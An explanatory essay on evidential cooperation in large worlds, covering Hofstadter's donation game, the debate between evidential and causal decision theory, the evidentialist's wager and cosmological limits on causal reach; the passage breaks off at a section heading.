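# Acausal cooperation as a way to serve values about regions beyond causal reach

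## Values about places no one here can reach, and the proposal to serve them

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal from decision theory, the study of rational choice. It concerns agents who care about what happens everywhere in the universe, including places they cannot affect. According to the proposal, such an agent should help other value systems where it lives. Its decision to help is evidence that agents elsewhere who decide in a similar way also help values other than their own, and some of them will be helping its values. The agents never communicate or learn what the others did.

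Almost every part of this proposal is open to dispute. It assumes that a correlation between two choices counts as a reason to act, that the universe contains a great many agents, and that some of those agents make decisions in similar ways but want different things. But the proposal makes little sense without the resource problem it addresses.

### What a share of resources can settle

A woman who wants less suffering everywhere can reduce it around her. If things go well, she and her successors may also come to control some of the resources in their part of the universe. They would decide how to use that share, but whoever controls the rest would decide what happens there. The same limit applies to someone who wants more flourishing everywhere.

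Writers on the long-term future have argued over how large a share of its resources a utilitarian could hope for. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the premise that for any strategy an AI with unintended goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much influence. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith illustrated the premise with a utilitarian and an agent that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Carlsmith doubts that the premise always holds, because a rival that burned whole galaxies to spread faster might outrun both. If it does hold, a utilitarian who starts with a tenth of the resources ends with roughly a tenth, and the other nine tenths become paperclips.

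Even a utilitarian who controlled all the resources here could use them only within her *causal reach*, the part of the universe that her actions could ever physically affect. Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding, so even a probe that left Earth today at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. Any suffering beyond her causal reach will be the same whether she controls a tenth of the resources here or all of them.

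How much a person should mind being unable to affect places beyond her causal reach depends on her values. *Universe-wide values* concern what happens everywhere, inside and outside causal reach. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses a fairly demanding test for them: a person has universe-wide values if a large enough impact beyond the region that light from here can reach would dominate her comparison of actions. *Local values* concern only the holder's own surroundings, group or region, and a person with only local values loses nothing by the limit on her reach. Probably most people hold some mixture. Finnveden treats the universe-wide part of a mixture as if it could argue for its own interests when the person decides.

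Universe-wide values are easy to confuse with "universalist" values, the literature's term for values that many agents across the universe share. A value can be universe-wide without being universalist. For example, a wish for as many paperclips as possible, everywhere, is universe-wide but may be very rare.

### The donation game

The case for ECL starts with a game that Oesterheld adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the 2017 paper that introduced the idea. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Sending C adds 2 dollars to every other player's payoff, while sending D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. The letter explains that the organiser picked the players because they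 think alike about odd problems such as this one.

| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 38 dollars | 0 dollars |
| She defects | 43 dollars | 5 dollars |

A player gets 5 dollars more by defecting, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such an option dominant, and the textbook advice is to take it. If all twenty defect, each gets 5 dollars instead of the 38 they would each have got if everyone had cooperated.

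In the next version, the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, deciding in exactly the same circumstances, and their decisions are deterministic. Defection is still dominant, and she still has no causal effect on anyone else's letter. But the two outcomes in which her choice differs from theirs can no longer occur. Either all twenty letters have a C on them or all twenty have a D, and she prefers the first outcome. Oesterheld then relaxes the assumption of exact copies step by step. One copy has forgotten some childhood memory, another plays better basketball, and a third got the letter in a different font. These differences don't affect the reasoning, so her choice is still strong evidence about theirs, though the evidence weakens as the differences grow.

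How much does it have to say? Let *p* be the chance she gives each other player of cooperating if she cooperates herself, and *q* the chance she gives each of them if she defects. Her expected payoffs are

- for cooperating: 19 × 2 × *p* = 38*p*
- for defecting: 5 + 38*q*

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when 38(*p* − *q*) is greater than 5, so *p* − *q* must be greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. If she expects 60 per cent of the others to cooperate when she does and 40 per cent when she does not, cooperating is worth 22.80 dollars to her and defecting 20.20. If the 60 per cent falls to 50, cooperating is worth only 19 dollars, and defecting is worth more.

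Only the gap matters here. A player who is sure that nearly everyone will cooperate whatever she does should defect. She may still have reason to cooperate if she expects little cooperation either way, for example if she thinks each other player is 20 per cent likely to cooperate if she does and 5 per cent likely if she doesn't. The required gap also shrinks as the number of players grows. With 1,001 players and the same payoffs, it would be a quarter of a percentage point, because she would be weighing her 5 dollars against possible gifts from a thousand people.

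A *correlated agent* is one whose choice a player considers more or less probable once she learns her own. *Acausal influence* is the size of that change in probability when neither choice causes the other, so in the donation game it is *p* − *q*. Oesterheld gives a general rule for two players who can each either keep a smaller benefit or give the other a larger one. Giving is worthwhile when the larger benefit exceeds the smaller one divided by the acausal influence. If each player is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, the influence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the larger benefit must be more than five thirds of the smaller one.

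Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), reports a prisoner's dilemma he ran by writing to twenty friends. Each friend made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which counted against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid both players 3 dollars if they both cooperated and 1 dollar if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 dollars and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned 57 dollars if everyone had cooperated and 19 dollars if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and earned 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 dollars each.

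Hofstadter had hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He argued that reasoning resembles arithmetic. Two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. If there is a rational answer to the letter, all rational players will find it, so each need only ask which answer would be better if everyone gave it. He called a group *superrational* if its members reason this way and each relies on the others to do so too. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to this reasoning. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. Then he worked out his best reply to that number and defected. Hofstadter objected that this kind of calculation favours defection however many others cooperate, because it treats the player's own choice as independent of theirs.

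The result is a reason not to assume that bright people in the same position will decide alike, though it does not show which answer was rational. Even the cooperators mostly had other motives. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Oesterheld takes this seriously and prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding than from shared rationality. He admits that if he received such a letter, he would not think his answer determined the others' with near certainty.

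### Causal and evidential reasoning

Two theories of rational choice disagree about the donation game. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act only by what it causes. Her letter doesn't cause anyone else to write anything, so she bases her choice on the 5 dollars and defects.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what she should expect to be true given that she does it. She cooperates if choosing C raises by more than 13 percentage points her estimate of how likely each of the others is to choose C.

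ECL in its full form needs EDT or one of several newer decision theories that also favour cooperation here. Oesterheld deliberately does not choose among them. Whether any of them is right is a separate question, and most decision theorists side with CDT.

### From twenty players to distant civilisations

The proposal replaces the players in the money puzzle with civilisations that can never make contact, and the players' bank balances with the civilisations' values. According to Oesterheld, the structure stays the same. Some distant agents make correlated decisions but have different goals. Each sometimes has a chance to serve others' values while giving up little of what it values itself, and none can cause any other to do anything.

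His example has two characters. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and lives in a place where hardly any is left. She can use her resources to remove the rest, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others with her values. Or she can use the same resources to create a society of people who live happily, make interesting art, do science and treat each other well, which is worth nothing to her but 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things.

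The second character lives far outside the first one's causal reach and cares about art and how interesting things are. Most of what could interest her already exists in her world, so further effort adds little. But her civilisation neglected everything else while making her world interesting, and it contains wars, loneliness, blood sports and miserable wild animals. She could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values.

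The suffering reducer and the art lover can each give the other something valuable while giving up little. If both pursue only their own values, the suffering reducer gets one last unit of what she values, but the misery in the art lover's world continues. If both help, each gains much more than they give up. They cannot make an agreement, but their decisions may be correlated. If the suffering reducer adopts a policy of helping others whenever they would gain much more than she gives up, she has reason to think the art lover is more likely to adopt it too.

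Oesterheld gives numbers only for the first character. If the same numbers apply in reverse to the art lover, the suffering reducer loses 1 unit of value by helping and gains 100 units multiplied by her acausal influence, so helping is worthwhile for her once that influence exceeds 1 percentage point. The calculation depends on comparing units of value between people with quite different goals, which Oesterheld concedes is difficult but assumes is possible at this stage.

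The agents who help the suffering reducer also do not have to be the ones she helps. She may benefit agents who can do nothing for her, while others whom she cannot benefit act on her values. Her choice is evidence about whether correlated agents follow a policy of helping, so any correlated agent who follows that policy and can relieve suffering can serve her values.

Oesterheld thinks that superrational arguments matter little between people on Earth, even those with different values. They can watch each other, reward help and punish cheating, so they have ordinary reasons to cooperate. They also usually know enough about one another that a person's own choice adds little evidence about what the others will do, and there are few of them. With a vast number of distant agents, even tiny correlations can add up to a large total.

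### Correlated agents with the same values and with different ones

The suffering reducer's choice is evidence about two kinds of agent, and they matter to her in different ways.

Some correlated agents elsewhere also want to reduce suffering. If she does what best reduces suffering in her world, they probably do what best reduces it in theirs. That is good for her values, but it rarely gives her a reason to act differently. They would have served her values without any theory of cooperation, and the act that is best when she considers only her own world is normally still best when she thinks of herself as one of thousands choosing together. Oesterheld similarly notes that there is no need to cooperate with near-copies, because they largely share one's values.

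There are exceptions. Suppose she wants somebody, somewhere, to prove a certain theorem, and sees no value in a second proof. It would be wasteful for every like-minded agent to work on it but bad if none did, so each might do best to flip a weighted coin. A person with mixed values may also find that her universe-wide concerns gain weight against her local ones, since a decision that favours the universe-wide ones is now accompanied by many similar decisions elsewhere.

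Correlated agents with different values can trade. Suppose a woman cares about reducing suffering, and some of the agents correlated with her care about art. They would not normally spend their resources on reducing suffering. If her choosing to promote art makes it more likely that they will, she has a reason to promote art that she would not otherwise have. ECL changes what people should do mainly through correlated agents whose values differ from their own.

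Her calculation must also include the loss from fellow suffering reducers. If she promotes art instead of reducing suffering, they probably will too, and suffering will go unrelieved in all their worlds. Suppose there are equal numbers of suffering reducers and art lovers, and so many of both that her own 1 unit hardly matters. Each reducer who also helps the other side loses her 1 unit, and each art lover who does so gains her 100. Helping is then worthwhile only if her choice is more than a hundredth as much evidence about an art lover's choice as about a fellow reducer's. If each art lover gained her only 2 units, it would have to be more than half as much.

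The proposal therefore depends heavily on how strongly the decisions of agents with different values correlate. Oesterheld is optimistic, reasoning that an agent can combine the same method of deciding with almost any goal. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, ECL may recommend little that a person would not already do.

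### How ECL differs from trade by simulation

People often confuse ECL with *acausal trade*, which usually refers to a different mechanism. In acausal trade as commonly described, two agents who cannot communicate have detailed models of each other, perhaps because each knows the other's source code. Each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that each agent predicts the other's behaviour instead of observing it.

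To decide what to do, the first agent must work out what the second will do, but that depends on what the first decides. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues that some programs can escape this regress and cooperate based on each other's code. Working out what another agent will do is still demanding, so discussions of acausal trade mostly concern superintelligent AI systems.

In ECL, an agent deliberates about her own choice and treats it as evidence about what everyone who deliberates similarly will choose, without simulating any of them. Oesterheld regards this as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know directly implies the correlation, so they don't need to model each other. He concludes that humans could practise it now. However, a person who relies on ECL cannot check whether a particular partner's cooperation depends on her own, as a trader with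 a good model of that partner could. She has to trust that strangers with other goals resemble her in the respects that matter.

### A short history

Oesterheld traces the basic argument for cooperating with someone who thinks as one does to papers by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981. Hofstadter named the idea "superrationality" and brought it to a wide audience in a 1983 column. The fullest treatment Oesterheld knew of was in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), which already makes the point that the recipient of help need not return it. The book also discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics but does not connect the two subjects. Nick Bostrom came closer in 2014, when he suggested in passing that if humanity built its AI in a cooperative way, this might make other civilisations more likely to do the same.

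Oesterheld's 2017 paper combined these ideas under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". He used "multiverse" loosely, for any universe large enough to hold many agents, including an ordinary universe of infinite extent. The present name avoids the misunderstanding that the idea requires multiple universes. It seems to have caught on gradually. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), which the Center kept adding to for years, lists a 2018 essay by Johannes Treutlein with the old name in its title. Of the nine entries from 2023, six have the new name in their titles and none has the old.

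That list is short, and a few people wrote most of the works on it. None of them dates from 2019 to 2022. In 2023, Treutlein published a formal model and Finnveden published eight pieces. In 2024, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred published an introduction and a set of replies to objections. Some of the research came from the Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. As of December 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* describes ECL as "not currently one of our research priorities" and gives no reason.

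## Deciding whether a correlation is a reason to act

A person considering ECL first has to decide what counts as a reason to act. If only an action's effects count, the suffering reducer who promotes art for strangers gives up a unit of value for nothing, and most of the proposal fails.

### A prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Company rules stop them from paying themselves, so each has authorised a 1 million dollar payment to the other, and both plan to flee once the money arrives. On the last morning the rules change, and each can now cancel the payment to the other and send herself 1,000 dollars instead. They cannot talk, they will never be in this position again, and each cares only about her own money.

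| Alice's payoff | Sue leaves the payment alone | Sue redirects it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the payment alone | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Alice redirects it | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Suppose that Sue is a near-copy of Alice, with the same habits of thought. Under CDT, Alice redirects the payment, because she cannot affect Sue's choice and gains 1,000 dollars by redirecting it, whatever Sue chooses. Sue probably reasons the same way, so they both leave with 1,000 dollars when they could have had a million.

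Under EDT, Alice makes the same calculation as a player in the donation game. Let *p* be the chance that Sue leaves her payment alone if Alice leaves hers alone, and *q* the chance that Sue does so if Alice redirects hers. Since 1,000 dollars is a thousandth of a million, Alice should leave the payment alone if *p* − *q* is more than a tenth of a percentage point. For near-copies, the difference would be far larger.

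Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival to both, concerns logical connections between choices. An agent who follows it treats her choice as settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. An exact copy of Alice runs the same procedure, so the two must choose alike and Alice should leave the payment alone. A near-copy runs a slightly different procedure, and FDT has no agreed account of when two different procedures are logically connected, or how strongly. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) offer only their best guess that the theory's supporters want it to favour cooperation in this case. This gap is awkward for ECL because an agent hopes to trade with agents whose values differ from hers, and these are near-copies at best. EDT has no such gap, because it counts any difference between *p* and *q*, whatever its source.

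### The case for counting only effects

Philosophers have mostly argued about this through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A person must choose between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. The opaque box contains 1 million dollars if a predictor, who examined her beforehand, expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. She knows that the predictor is usually right.

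David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* works through his version, which has the same payoffs as Alice and Sue's. Under EDT, a player should cooperate if the chance that both players make the same choice is above 50.05 per cent.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and a friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. They also object that EDT tells an agent to perform the act she would most like to learn that she had performed, even if that act does nothing to bring about the good outcome it indicates. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor put the million in the opaque box, but it doesn't cause the money to be there.

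Neal makes this objection in a form that applies almost unchanged to ECL. Suppose that Alice and Sue belong to a population of embezzlers, and that some unknown fraction of them would leave the payment alone. Alice's choice is one observation from that population. If she leaves the payment alone, she should raise her estimates of the fraction and of the chance that Sue does the same. But the fraction itself doesn't change. Nobody predicted Alice's choice in particular, and Sue's choice is as good a guide to any other embezzler's as it is to Alice's. So Alice would be giving up 1,000 dollars just to raise her estimates. Someone who practises ECL is in the same position, because no distant civilisation has predicted or copied her, and her choice is one observation of how agents like her decide.

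Neal also asks how far supporters of EDT would follow it. Suppose that people who take one box find the million 20 per cent of the time, and people who take both find it 10 per cent of the time. EDT then recommends taking one box, which means giving up 1,000 dollars despite an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. Neal thinks some supporters would do it, since it doubles their chance of the million. ECL requires the same willingness, usually with weaker correlations.

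The latest large survey of philosophers, from 2020, found no majority for either answer to Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of 1,071 respondents, about 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one, while the rest mostly gave some other answer. Decision theorists, who know the arguments best, lean much further towards two boxes, which is CDT's answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the same survey, covers a small group of 48 decision theorists, of whom 73 per cent chose two boxes and 21 per cent one.

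### The smoking lesion

A medical example seems to show that EDT can lead to plainly bad decisions. Susan enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get lung cancer more often, but in her world smoking doesn't cause it. A lesion that some people are born with causes both the cancer and a tendency to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that Susan should smoke if she likes. Yet smoking looks like evidence that she has the lesion, so under EDT it seems she should abstain.

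Statisticians call this pattern confounding. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses it to state the two theories precisely. Let *A* be the act and *U* how well things go for the agent.

- Under EDT, she chooses the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the expected value of *U* given that she does *a*.
- Under CDT, she chooses the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the expected value of *U* if an outside intervention set her act to *a*.

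A correlation between an act and an outcome can be a poor reason to act when something else influences both. In an example Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, chewing gum lowers the risk of dying from a throat abscess from 99 to 89 per cent among people with a certain gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. But most people who chew gum have the gene, so chewers die far more often than non-chewers. Someone who looked only at that correlation would stop chewing gum, even though chewing lowers her risk.

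Defenders of EDT reply with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in 1982. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice whether she wants to. Once she has felt the craving, or "tickle", lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. EDT relies on her own estimates, in which smoking and the lesion are no longer correlated, so it allows her to smoke even though the correlation still holds across the population.

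The same defence might also remove EDT's reason for Alice to cooperate. If Susan learns nothing more from her act once she has noticed her craving, then perhaps Alice learns nothing more about Sue from her choice once she has noticed her first inclination. Neal quotes and accepts a reply from Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. If what Alice and Sue share affects their choices by giving them an inclination, then Alice should ignore the correlation once she has noticed hers. But if they share a way of deliberating, she can find out where it leads only by finishing her deliberation, and until then her choice remains evidence about Sue's. Neal agrees that EDT and CDT conflict here, but thinks that CDT is right.

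Evidential decision theory (EDT) can support cooperation only where agents' choices are correlated through their deliberation. If an agent helps distant strangers on a warm impulse, her choice is evidence about agents with similar impulses, but she had most of that evidence as soon as she felt the impulse. If she instead helps because she has worked through the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), her choice is evidence about how others who work through it choose.

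Causalists do not find the tickle defence very convincing. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that a supporter of EDT who sets the craving aside is in effect correcting for a confounder, which is causal reasoning. Oesterheld instead thinks that Susan's correlation and Alice's differ in kind, because a lesion causes Susan's and the similarity of two decision procedures accounts for Alice's. Under some theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, only the second kind is a reason to act. So a person can reject EDT because of the smoking lesion and still hold a theory that supports ECL.

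### Getting rich and betting on the past

Supporters of EDT often point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. They ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. The predictor rewards people who are disposed to take one box, so by the time a two-boxer chooses, the most she can get is a thousand dollars.

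No experiment could decide between these views. Oesterheld notes that if he won money by cooperating with an exact copy, a causal decision theorist would say the copy was going to cooperate anyway, so he could have won more by defecting. The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Sjölander complains that people on both sides claim their theory performs better without defining performance. In Newcomb's problem, the definition determines which theory does better. EDT does better if performance means the average winnings of the people who follow each theory, while CDT does better if it means what one person gains from changing her act while the boxes stay as they are.

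Neal thinks the intuition for taking one box comes from imagining a nearly perfect predictor. In his view, such accuracy would require simulating each person's thoughts, so the person choosing could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the original, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars, and if she is the simulation, it causes the original to receive a million. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain is 499,500 dollars, so CDT also favours one box. This somewhat weakens the argument from riches, but it doesn't support ECL, because ECL involves no simulations.

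Ahmed describes a case that is harder for causal decision theory (CDT) to handle. Bob has written a proposition on a slip of paper, and you must take either Bet 1 or Bet 2 on it. The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | win 10 dollars | lose 1 dollar |
| Take Bet 2 | win 1 dollar | lose 10 dollars |

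Ahmed describes two bets on the proposition that the past caused you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins 10 dollars if the proposition is true and loses one if it is false. Bet 2 wins one dollar if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more in either case, and nothing you do now can change the past, so Ahmed argues that any genuine causal decision theory favours Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so the proposition is false and you lose a dollar. If you take Bet 2 because the past caused you to, you win a dollar. Bet 1 looks better because of two outcomes that cannot happen, winning 10 dollars with Bet 1 and losing 10 with Bet 2.

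In his part of Nguyen and Aldred's collection, Sylvester Kollin describes two causalist responses. James Joyce has questioned whether this is a genuine decision problem, while Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren have amended the standard theory to handle it. Kollin also cites Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's sequence of bets, which can leave a causal decision theorist with a sure loss. An updateless version of causal decision theory, which keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, avoids that loss.

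The bet on the past is a good reason to doubt that dominance always settles what to do, but it supports ECL less than it might seem to. The bet is perfectly correlated with the proposition, which makes some outcomes impossible. A causalist could give up dominance in such cases and keep it everywhere else, including for distant near-copies, where every combination of choices remains possible.

### What a causal decision theorist can still accept

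A causal decision theorist can have reason to cooperate with copies of herself if she commits to it before the copies are made. In Oesterheld's example, a powerful being announces that it will copy her atom by atom tonight and make her play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. It also leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If she does nothing, all the players will defect. If she uses the book today to commit to cooperating, she causes her future self to cooperate, and the copies as well, because they will be made from that future self. Causal decision theory therefore strongly recommends using the book.

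She could resolve once to act, from now on, as she would have committed herself to act today, rather than make a separate commitment for every such game. But the resolution covers only copies that come into being afterwards, since those are the only ones it affects. Her future self has no influence on a civilisation that already exists beyond her causal reach, so the resolution gives her no reason to help it.

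Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his argument holds even for causal decision theorists if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, the universe constantly splits into branches, each with its own version of everyone in it. Enormous numbers of near-copies of a person therefore come into being all the time, and a commitment she makes today is a cause of what her later versions do in every branch that splits off from now on. In the 2020 survey, 19 per cent of the philosophers who answered a question about quantum mechanics accepted or leaned towards this interpretation.

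It is much weaker. The people her commitment affects begin as versions of her, with her values, so she has little to gain by trading with them. Trade becomes useful only as their values drift apart, or if the commitment passes to successors who come to want different things in different branches. The arrangement excludes branches that split off before she committed herself and civilisations whose choices her commitment never affects.

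### The evidentialist's wager

An altruist may not have to decide whether CDT or EDT is right. MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that even if she thinks CDT is probably correct, she should usually act on EDT, because much more is at stake if EDT is correct.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and none otherwise. Each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

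- Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B, so the stake is 1 life.
- Under EDT, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation. Taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1. The stake is 8.8 lives.

Suppose the agent gives EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right and CDT 99 per cent, and weights each theory's stake by its probability. The weighted stakes are 0.088 lives for EDT and 0.99 for CDT, so she takes both boxes.

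Then she remembers that many other people may face problems like hers. Her choice has no effect on them, so CDT's stake stays at 1 life. Under EDT, however, each agent whose choice correlates with hers adds to the stake, because an altruist also cares about the lives those agents save. If another agent is 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if she does, that agent adds 0.088 lives. To balance CDT's stake, EDT's must grow to 11.25 times its original size, or 99 lives, which takes 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues think that number is modest, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10,000 trillion future lives.

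| Credence in EDT | Agents needed, if each correlates at 1 percentage point |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 |
| 1 per cent | about 1,025 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 11,250 |
| 1 in a million | about 11.4 million |

Everyone in this example wants lives saved, but ECL concerns agents who want different things. Take the suffering reducer and the art lovers again, each able to give up 1 unit to create 100 for the other side. Suppose there are 10,000 art lovers and 10,000 other suffering reducers elsewhere, and her helping raises the probability that each of them helps by 1 percentage point. Under EDT, she expects to gain 10,000 units from the art lovers, but to lose 100 through the other suffering reducers and 1 through her own help. The net gain is 9,899 units. Even at 1 per cent credence in EDT, the weighted gain is about 99 units, compared with a weighted loss of 0.99 under CDT.

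If her choice gave her no evidence about the art lovers, helping would lose her 101 units under EDT, and the wager would count against helping. So the wager makes EDT's recommendation decisive, whether that is to help or not, but it cannot establish that EDT recommends helping strangers with other values.

### Whether to take the wager

The wager assumes that people should hedge when they are unsure which theory of rational choice is correct. MacAskill and colleagues support this with variations on Newcomb's problem. In one, box A is empty and box B may contain a million dollars, depending on the prediction. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in CDT loses nothing by CDT's standard if she takes only box B, and by EDT's standard she gains a great deal. It would be odd for her to disregard that gain. In two other cases, people's judgements seem to depend on the stakes. When box A may contain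 a million doses of a cure and box B contains a stick of gum, most people feel that the gum is not worth the risk. When box B instead contains a million doses, and the gum is in box A with the uncertain doses, they feel that she should take both boxes.

The empty-box case shows only that a theory one doubts can break a tie. The gum case goes further, but it relies on an intuition about an extreme example. Nguyen and Aldred say the wager rests on *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, a rule that multiplies how good an act is under each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues need only some rule by which large enough stakes outweigh a low credence. They still face a regress, because a person who is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about rules for handling that uncertainty, and then about rules for choosing among those rules.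 One rule for handling the uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most probable, and a person who favours CDT and uses this rule never hedges. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the regress has a solution and call it an open question whether people ought to hedge.

The stakes under EDT and CDT can be compared on a common scale, because the two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good a saved life is. Two moral theories may have no such scale. A critic might object that the common scale guarantees EDT the larger stake. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an agent whose evil twin faces a half-sized version of her problem and gives his winnings to an anti-charity that cancels out her donations dollar for dollar. In this case, $10,000 is at stake under CDT and only $4,800 under EDT. The example shows that EDT's stake need not be larger, but they also think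 such cases are rare. An altruist who accepts the common scale will therefore nearly always find EDT's stake larger, so the critic's objection remains largely unanswered.

The wager favours different acts depending on whether the agents correlated with the decision-maker outnumber the anti-correlated ones, who tend to do the opposite of what she does. If the anti-correlated agents are more numerous, the stakes under EDT still grow, but EDT favours taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues say that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But if she has no idea which group is larger, the possible gains and losses still cancel out in her estimate, so she needs a reason to expect more agents who resemble her than agents who do the reverse. MacAskill and colleagues offer one based on ordinary induction, since she knows of one agent who decides as she does, herself, and has no particular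 reason to think she is special.

The remaining objection is that the wager is fanatical. In the table above, enough correlated agents can make up for any nonzero credence in EDT, however low. If the universe is infinite, MacAskill and colleagues find that any credence above zero is enough on at least one leading way of comparing infinite worlds. This resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that it outweighs your near-certainty that he is lying. The objection still applies if you accept that many tiny influences can add up reliably over many agents, because those influences all depend on the same doubtful premise and give you no reason to act if CDT is right.

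Nguyen and Aldred accept that the objection applies to anyone who is almost certain of CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager. They deny that such certainty is justified, and the disagreement among philosophers supports them. About a fifth of decision theorists and nearly a third of philosophers favour one-boxing, so a credence of one in a million in EDT or some similar theory would take extraordinary confidence in one's own judgement. At a credence of 10 per cent, the wager is an ordinary bet on a view that informed people hold, and it needs very few correlated agents. Someone who has weighed the arguments and still puts EDT at one in a million can reasonably refuse the wager, which leaves her only the cooperation that many-worlds allows.

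## Judging how large the world is and how many correlated agents it holds

Someone who accepts that a correlation can be a reason to act still needs agents to correlate with. A single distant stranger who is 1 percentage point more likely to help if she helps gives her almost no reason to do so. ECL therefore depends on there being a great many such strangers, though nobody has ever observed one.

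### What people here can affect and what they can see

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far light can travel if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He measures distances as they are today, leaving out later expansion. Light that set out at the Big Bang can never get further than 62.9 billion light years. It could have covered 46.4 billion of them in the 13.8 billion years since then, and a signal sent now can cover at most the remaining 16.5 billion.

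| Region | Radius in light years | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe: everything an action here could ever influence | 16.5 billion | about 20 billion |
| Observable universe: everything whose signals have had time to arrive | 46.4 billion | about 400 billion |
| Eventually observable universe: everything that will ever be visible from here | 62.9 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Ultimately observable universe: everything that travellers from here could ever see | 79.4 billion | about 2 trillion |

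The first two galaxy counts come from Ord, and the others are those counts scaled up by volume. His "affectable universe" is the region within causal reach. It holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe and loses about three galaxies each year. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth as much matter. A civilisation now more than 33 billion light years away will never affect anything that people here can affect.

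These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Recent observations are some evidence against this. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino, 2026) cites a preference of 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations for dark energy that changes over time, below the five that physicists usually want before announcing a discovery. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fits one model in which a future change in dark energy is 93.8 per cent likely and could end in the collapse of the universe. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes collapse as a remote possibility. For now, the expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

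If space kept expanding but the acceleration died away, a signal from here might reach any number of galaxies. Ord points out that in a large enough universe, each civilisation would still end up with a finite share of resources, because it would meet other expanding civilisations on every side. Some partners in evidential cooperation would then become neighbours who could bargain in the ordinary way.

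### What probably lies beyond

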